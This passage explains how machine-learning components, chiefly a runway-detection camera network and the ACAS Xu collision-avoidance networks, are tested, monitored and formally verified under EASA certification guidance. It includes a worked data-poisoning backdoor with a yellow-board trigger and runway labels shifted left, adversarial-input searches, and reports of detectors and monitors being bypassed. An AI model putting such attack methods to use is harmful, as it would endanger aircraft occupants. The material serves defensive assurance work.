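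The table below applies this to the targets that certification guidance sets for large aeroplanes. It assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year and treats each hour as an independent trial.

| Worst effect of a failure | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
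| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

EASA initially caps machine learning at the "major" level, which is also about the highest level a large manufacturer could reach by testing. A single failure would lengthen the test, and the test would have to be restarted after any change to the model.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing could not establish the reliability required of conventional life-critical software in any practical amount of time. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result the same year using Bayesian statistics. They showed that someone who starts with no useful prior knowledge and sees a system run for a certain time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Development assurance makes up for the limits of testing in conventional software but does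 much less for a neural network's weights, so the argument applies more strongly to neural networks.

Some statistical tools seem to get around the limit by extrapolating from a modest sample. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems with RoMA, a method that estimates how often small random disturbances make a network misclassify an input. RoMA fits a normal curve to the network's scores for wrong answers and calculates the failure probability from the curve's tail, so it can produce very small estimates. On collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, its estimates came within 1% of exact counts. This is good evidence for the range that Levy and Perl could check. But an estimate of one in a billion would depend on the curve's shape far beyond the sampled data, and they acknowledge that the normal assumption does not hold for every kind of input.

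### From errors per image to failures per approach

The main reply is that the network doesn't have to meet the target alone. Cima and colleagues explain that the safety assessment in the first EASA-Daedalean study, on visual landing guidance, combined the network's generalisation guarantee with filtering and runtime monitoring. An error on a single image then causes harm only if it gets past the other safeguards.

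In theory, filtering over successive images can greatly reduce how often the system gives wrong guidance. Suppose the runway camera takes 1,000 images per approach and misplaces the runway on one image in 1,000, and the filter gives wrong guidance only after five bad images in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of five in a row at any given point is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, and the filter gives wrong guidance on about one approach in a trillion.

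But errors on successive images are not independent, because the glare that causes an error in one image is still there in the next. Suppose a bad image has a 90% chance of being followed by another. At ten images per second, errors then last about one second on average. The error rate per image is still one in 1,000, but a run of bad images begins on about one approach in ten. About two thirds of these runs reach five images, so the filter gives wrong guidance on about 6% of approaches. Both calculations use the same error rate per image, which is the figure that the generalisation bound covers, but their results differ by a factor of more than 60 billion.

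The type of error also matters. If the corners jitter at random by two pixels, averaging 25 images reduces the error to about 0.4 pixels, but a steady two-pixel offset remains. Cima and colleagues therefore looked more closely in their second study, on detecting other aircraft, at how to categorise errors and measure uncertainty when a network feeds a tracking filter. The applicant can also avoid the independence assumption by treating a whole approach as one trial and counting how often the complete system gives wrong guidance. This method is sounder, but the sample size is then the number of approaches, so the limits on testing apply again.

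Validating a monitor also takes a lot of data. A monitor that catches 99% of wrong outputs would reduce the failure rate a hundredfold. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99%, the team needs about 300 independent wrong outputs, and the monitor must catch them all. If the camera produces a wrong output on one approach in 1,000, collecting 300 takes about 300,000 approaches. The team could produce errors artificially, but it would then have to show that the monitor catches natural errors just as well.

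Redundancy also depends on independence. Two systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were unrelated. If just 1% of failures have a cause that affects both, such as fog in front of two cameras, they would fail together about once in 10 million hours. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli added that testing cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either.

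A better second channel works on a different principle from the camera. Glare is unlikely to make a radio landing aid or satellite positioning fail, so engineers can use physics, instead of a count of joint failures, to argue that the channels are independent. This design can make a moderately reliable camera useful, but it also makes much of the safety case depend on equipment that does not use machine learning.

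### Learning without labels

All these calculations require a way to tell whether an output is wrong. An unsupervised model might sort flights into groups with no correct grouping to compare against, so the applicant would have to define what counts as an error before it could bound the error. In Issue 2, EASA says that LM-04 and LM-14 may be harder to satisfy with unsupervised learning, and gives this as one of its main reasons for initially limiting such models to assurance level D.

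EASA suggests that an applicant with an unsupervised model could label the data, train a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, and use it to help meet some of the objectives. A bound for the supervised model covers the unsupervised one only to the extent that the two agree on new inputs, which the applicant would have to test separately.

### When operating conditions change

Statistical bounds also assume that the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the data used to calculate the bound. If airports install new runway lights and 2% of approaches now look different from anything in the test set, the camera's error can rise by as much as 0.02. This is more than three times the ε of 0.006 obtained with 100,000 images, and the original calculation does not account for this increase.

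EASA provides for planned changes. When a company seeks approval to use an already approved model at another airport, LM-04 and LM-14 apply again, along with the objectives for collecting and verifying data. For unplanned changes, Cima and colleagues call a check that inputs fit the development distribution "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance.

A monitor that examines one image at a time can still miss a change in how often each condition occurs. Suppose the camera's error is 0.5% by day and 5% at dusk, and dusk accounts for 10% of approaches in the test data. The average error is 0.95%. If a new winter timetable raises the share of dusk approaches to 30%, the average rises to 1.85%, even though each image still resembles those in the test data. An operator can catch this by logging the conditions of each approach and comparing their shares with those in the test set.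 If the applicant reported the error separately for day and dusk, the operator can also calculate the new average without another test.

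## Tests and proofs of stability and robustness

In Issue 2, EASA sets separate objectives for stability (small disturbances cause only small changes in the model's output) and robustness (the model behaves acceptably in adverse conditions), because a model can lack either despite a low average error. For example, a model that locates runway corners in camera images could move a corner by 50 pixels in response to slight sensor noise, or fail whenever snow covers the markings.

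| Objective | What varies | What the applicant examines |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Training data, starting weights, training settings | Whether retraining gives a similar model |
| LM-12 | The trained model's input, for instance through sensor noise | Whether the output stays steady across the whole ODD |
| LM-13 | Conditions, including bad weather, inputs outside the ODD and adversarial inputs | Whether the trained model still behaves acceptably |
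| IMP-06 | The model itself, through conversion | Whether the inference model keeps the required properties |
| IMP-09 | The inference model's input | The same as LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | Conditions, including bad weather and inputs outside the ODD | Whether the inference model still behaves acceptably |

The applicant chooses the measures and acceptable levels before training, under LM-02. EASA gives no numbers because the right level depends on the use, but it wants the disturbances in stability tests to represent the ODD. The camera team might measure its sensor's noise at dusk and require that noise at that level never move a predicted corner by more than one pixel.

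For LM-11, the team can retrain the network several times with different starting weights, some images replaced and a few labels wrong. It then needs to compare the resulting networks' errors in dusk, haze and other difficult conditions, not just their average errors. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google found that networks with nearly identical scores on held-out data could differ much more on harder inputs, even if only the random starting point of training had changed.

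LM-12 covers ordinary inputs, edge cases (one parameter has a rare or extreme value), corner cases (several do at once) and singular points, where the calculation behaves irregularly, as when a compass heading jumps from 359° to 0°. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) notes that the cells used to count data can also be used to check stability, although having many dimensions makes full coverage as hard for stability checks as for data counts.

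For LM-13, EASA lists edge cases, corner cases and singular points inside the ODD, inputs outside it, and adversarial cases. The list for IMP-10 is the same but omits singular points and adversarial cases. This is odd because the aircraft runs the inference model, not the trained model. Rounding the weights can remove some adversarial inputs and create others, so a search on the trained model may miss inputs that affect the inference model. An applicant could partly address this through IMP-06, by including resistance to adversarial inputs among the properties that conversion must preserve.

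### Adversarial inputs and deliberate attacks

Random noise is a poor way to find adversarial inputs. In a network that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by +1 or −1 and adds the results, noise that randomly moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 typically changes the total by about 1, because most of the changes cancel. Moving each pixel by the same amount in the direction that matches the sign of its multiplier raises the total by 100. Real networks are more complicated, but the same effect helps explain how a camera can pass thousands of noise tests and still fail on an image that looks identical to one it passed.

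Such searches are useful even if nobody will attack the camera, because they show where the network is weakest. EASA treats deliberate attacks separately, under information security. Objectives IS-01 to IS-03 cover identifying the threats, choosing protections and checking that they work. The threats include evasion, in which an attacker makes small changes to the input to cause a large error, and "oracle" attacks, in which the attacker sends the model many inputs and studies the outputs, often to prepare a more harmful attack. For evasion, EASA refers applicants to the adversarial tests of LM-13.

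Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters the training data. Someone at a labelling contractor could add images that show a small yellow board beside the runway, with every runway corner labelled 20 pixels too far left. The trained model would do well on clean test images and misplace the corners only when the board appeared. EASA suggests testing for this with STRIP, which blends other images into an input and checks how much the output changes. If it hardly changes, a hidden trigger may be controlling it.

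EASA says that no known protection works in all cases and that a machine-learning component's defences may degrade faster than those of standard aviation technology. It wants such systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act divides the subject similarly. It requires resilience to errors and faults, and lists data poisoning and adversarial examples under cybersecurity. NPA 2025-07, EASA's response to the Act, includes technical robustness among its elements, according to Halldale. The proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI verification tools that work without independent human checks, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. An applicant under those rules therefore could not let an AI tool sign off the robustness tests without an independent human check.

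EASA's Proposed Issue 03 covers reinforcement learning systems, in which a small error can grow because each action changes the model's next input. The draft also allows off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*.

### A proof on a network with two inputs

Testing can find failures, but however many images the team tries, others remain untried. A formal method covers every input in a stated set at once. This tiny network shows how:

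y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the output y is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The team wants to prove that y stays at or above 0.5 when each input changes by up to 0.1 in either direction.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Here x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sum therefore lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and their difference between 0 and 0.4. Neither can be negative, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged. Subtracting the largest difference from the smallest sum, and the smallest difference from the largest sum, gives a range for y of 0.4 to 1.2. The method cannot prove the claim, because 0.4 is below 0.5.

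The claim is true all the same. An output of 0.4 would require x₁ to be 0.5 in the first ReLU and 0.7 in the second, which is impossible because both use the same x₁. A method that tracks the formulas avoids this mistake. Since both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. The true range is therefore 0.6 to 1.0, and the claim holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the set.

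In a network with many layers, the overestimation from interval arithmetic builds up, and the computed range can become too wide to be useful. A proof that fails for this reason doesn't show that the network is unstable, and the team may only need a better method.

### What an exact answer costs

If each input can vary by 0.2 instead, x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.2 to 0.6, so the second ReLU may or may not output zero. An exact solver handles the two cases separately. When x₁ is at least x₂, y is 2x₂, which can fall to 0.4. When x₁ is less than x₂, y is x₁ + x₂, which stays above 0.8. The claim that y is at least 0.5 is now false, and the solver returns a counterexample, such as x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, where y is 0.4.

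Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Good solvers rule out most of these cases in large groups. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but no known method can efficiently find one, or rule one out, for every network. This result concerns the hardest problems, and many practical ones are much easier.

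When NASA compared its own tools with EASA's objectives in 2021, it noted that some of its results applied only to ReLU networks. Solvers have to approximate other activation functions because, unlike ReLU, they do not split into two straight pieces.

EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but says they currently appear "limited to local evaluations", meaning proofs about a small region around a chosen input. It also suggests using them to search for failures. Mixed-integer linear programming, for example, uses a binary variable for each ReLU that could be active or inactive within the region, and searches for the worst input there. The applicant can add the inputs found this way to the training data and retrain.

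### Showing that conversion preserved the model

EASA expects more of formal methods in the implementation step. Under IMP-06, the applicant lists the properties that the inference model should keep, and EASA expects specific verification methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary to show that the model has kept them. Elsewhere in Issue 2, EASA is less strict and mentions alternatives, such as analysing the implementation or getting the same results on the same test data.

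If conversion rounds one weight of the small network, so that the first ReLU receives x₁ + 0.95x₂ instead of x₁ + x₂, the output falls by 0.05x₂. This drop is between 0.015 and 0.025 for the original set of inputs, so the converted network stays within a tolerance of 0.03 everywhere in the set. Running the same test images through both versions would check the difference in output only for those images.

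This property is easier to state than robustness because the trained model's output serves as the correct answer for every input, so nobody has to specify the runway's position. It isn't necessarily easier to prove, because the solver has to analyse two networks together and the same size limits apply. For a large camera network, the applicant would probably have to combine tests with an analysis of how much error each rounding step can introduce.

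Proofs can also fail because of rounding in the computer. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited small differences between ideal and floating-point arithmetic to find adversarial inputs for networks that an exact verifier had declared robust. IMP-07 is therefore important for anyone relying on a proof, because in it EASA asks the applicant to assess differences between the computers used for training and for verification, including their mathematical libraries.

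### Trials on collision avoidance and maintenance

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is the usual test case for formal methods in aviation. Its research version uses 45 networks, each with five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs connected by about 13,000 weights. Christensen and colleagues describe Reluplex, the solver that Katz's team built, as the first of its kind designed for deep networks, and credit it with proving ten properties of these networks. One property was that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards it. In the original results, however, Reluplex proved many of the properties but also found counterexamples and sometimes ran out of time.

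Solvers have improved a great deal since then. The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, turned the ten properties into 186 questions about the 45 networks, and the best tools now settle nearly all of them within a time limit of about two minutes each. About a quarter of the answers are counterexamples.

Even when correct, these proofs don't show that the system prevents collisions, because each covers only a single decision. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder flying in a straight line. Even so, they found encounters in which the aircraft collided while following the early networks' advisories.

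In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, 2023), EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace examined a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from a series of sensor readings. The team could ask whether small disturbances change the estimate too much, and whether the estimate falls, as it should, when the signs of wear increase. Collins also supplied three such networks to VNN-COMP. They take 400 to 800 inputs and have roughly 60,000 to 260,000 weights, so they are much larger than the ACAS Xu networks. However, the stability and wear properties apply only around chosen readings.

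MLEAP's third task continued this work by comparing formal methods with statistical tests and with empirical tests, which rely on trials and expert judgement (EASA, 2024). For ACAS Xu, the project divided the ODD into parts to match the 45 networks and required an advisory every second. Galibert and colleagues classify image disturbances by level, including pixels, objects, scenes and whole scenarios. For the runway camera, these could be sensor noise, worn markings, fog, and another aircraft entering the runway. Formal methods handle pixel noise most easily because a range for each pixel describes it exactly. A set of inputs that contains every kind of worn marking, or every French accent for MLEAP's speech system, is much harder to define.

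### Proofs about runway images

A runway detector usually outputs a box around the runway, and the natural measure of success is the area where this box overlaps the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. In 2024, Noémie Cohen, Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues developed a way to bound this ratio and tried it on runway detection during landing approaches. If the correct box is 100 by 20 pixels and a proof shows that no edge moves by more than two pixels, the worst case is a box of 96 by 16, which gives a ratio of about 77%. That might be enough to tell the pilot that a runway is ahead, but guidance to touchdown needs much tighter limits.

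The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to whether a solver can handle it. VNN-COMP has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but only with very small disturbances, which leave most of its ReLUs fixed as either active or inactive. The same tools can fail on a much smaller network if the disturbance is large. The solver α,β-CROWN won the competition every year from 2021 to 2025, mostly by computing tight ranges quickly on graphics processors and splitting cases only where necessary.

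For full-sized detectors, researchers often use statistical methods instead. In 2025 Alya Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to runway detectors from the widely used YOLO family. The method uses held-out images to calculate how much to enlarge each predicted box so that it contains the runway as often as required. This works for networks of any size, but the guarantee holds only on average over similar images and does not cover adversarial ones.

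### How much of the ODD a proof covers

A local proof covers very little of the input domain. Suppose a team scales the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network to run from 0 to 1 and proves stability within 0.01 of each of a million sampled points. Each proof covers 0.02⁵ of the domain, or about three parts in a billion, so together they cover at most 0.32%. With 10,000 pixels instead of five inputs, the share is negligible. This comparison is somewhat unfair because real images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, but nobody can describe that part precisely enough to prove that the samples cover it.

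Pixel ranges also describe weather badly. In a standard formula for haze, each pixel becomes a mixture of the original scene and the brightness of the haze. If 70% of the original light gets through, a dark pixel of 0.1 in front of haze of brightness 0.8 becomes 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. A proof that allows each pixel to change by 0.01 covers many patterns of noise that no camera would produce, but it does not cover this image, where the pixel has changed by 0.21.

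A better approach is to put the haze formula in front of the network and let the solver vary the amount of light that gets through, say from 70% to 100%. The set of inputs then has one dimension instead of 10,000, so the solver can handle large changes to the image. The result still applies only to the chosen runway images, and only as far as the formula matches real haze. Glare is harder to model because it depends on the windscreen, the lens and the angle of the sun.

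Retraining on adversarial cases offers no guarantee either. It corrects the failures the search found, but it also changes the weights, so it can create new failures, and any proof about the old network no longer applies. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine published defences against adversarial inputs and defeated seven, one of them only partially. Most of these defences made failures harder to find without removing them. The applicant should therefore repeat the search after retraining, preferably with a different method, and treat a search that finds no failures as evidence about that search only.

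EASA also expects the system to be monitored in operation. Under EXP-05 to EXP-07, the system should check that its inputs stay inside the ODD, in both range and distribution, that its outputs stay within their performance limits, and that its confidence is high enough. To detect unfamiliar images, the camera could compare the network's internal response to each image with its responses to training images, and withdraw its output if the difference exceeds a threshold chosen by the team. If 1% of ordinary images exceed the threshold, a camera taking 1,000 images per approach will raise about ten false alarms. Waiting for ten suspicious images in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but at ten images per second, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second would cover 70 metres before the warning.

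Such a monitor is more useful against smoke or an unusual runway than against an attacker, because an adversarial image can have normal brightness, contrast and visibility, which puts it well inside the ODD. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that they could bypass ten proposed methods for detecting such images, in some cases by searching for an input that fooled both the network and the detector.

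Most of these problems don't arise for small networks with few inputs. For a collision-avoidance network, the team can divide the full range of its five inputs into boxes and try to prove the required property in each, splitting any box where the proof fails. This would also cover the situations between the table entries that Christensen and colleagues checked one by one. A few lines of conventional software can then confirm in flight that all five inputs are within the proven range. The runway camera has no equivalent check, because no set of limits on its pixel values separates a runway in haze from one behind smoke.
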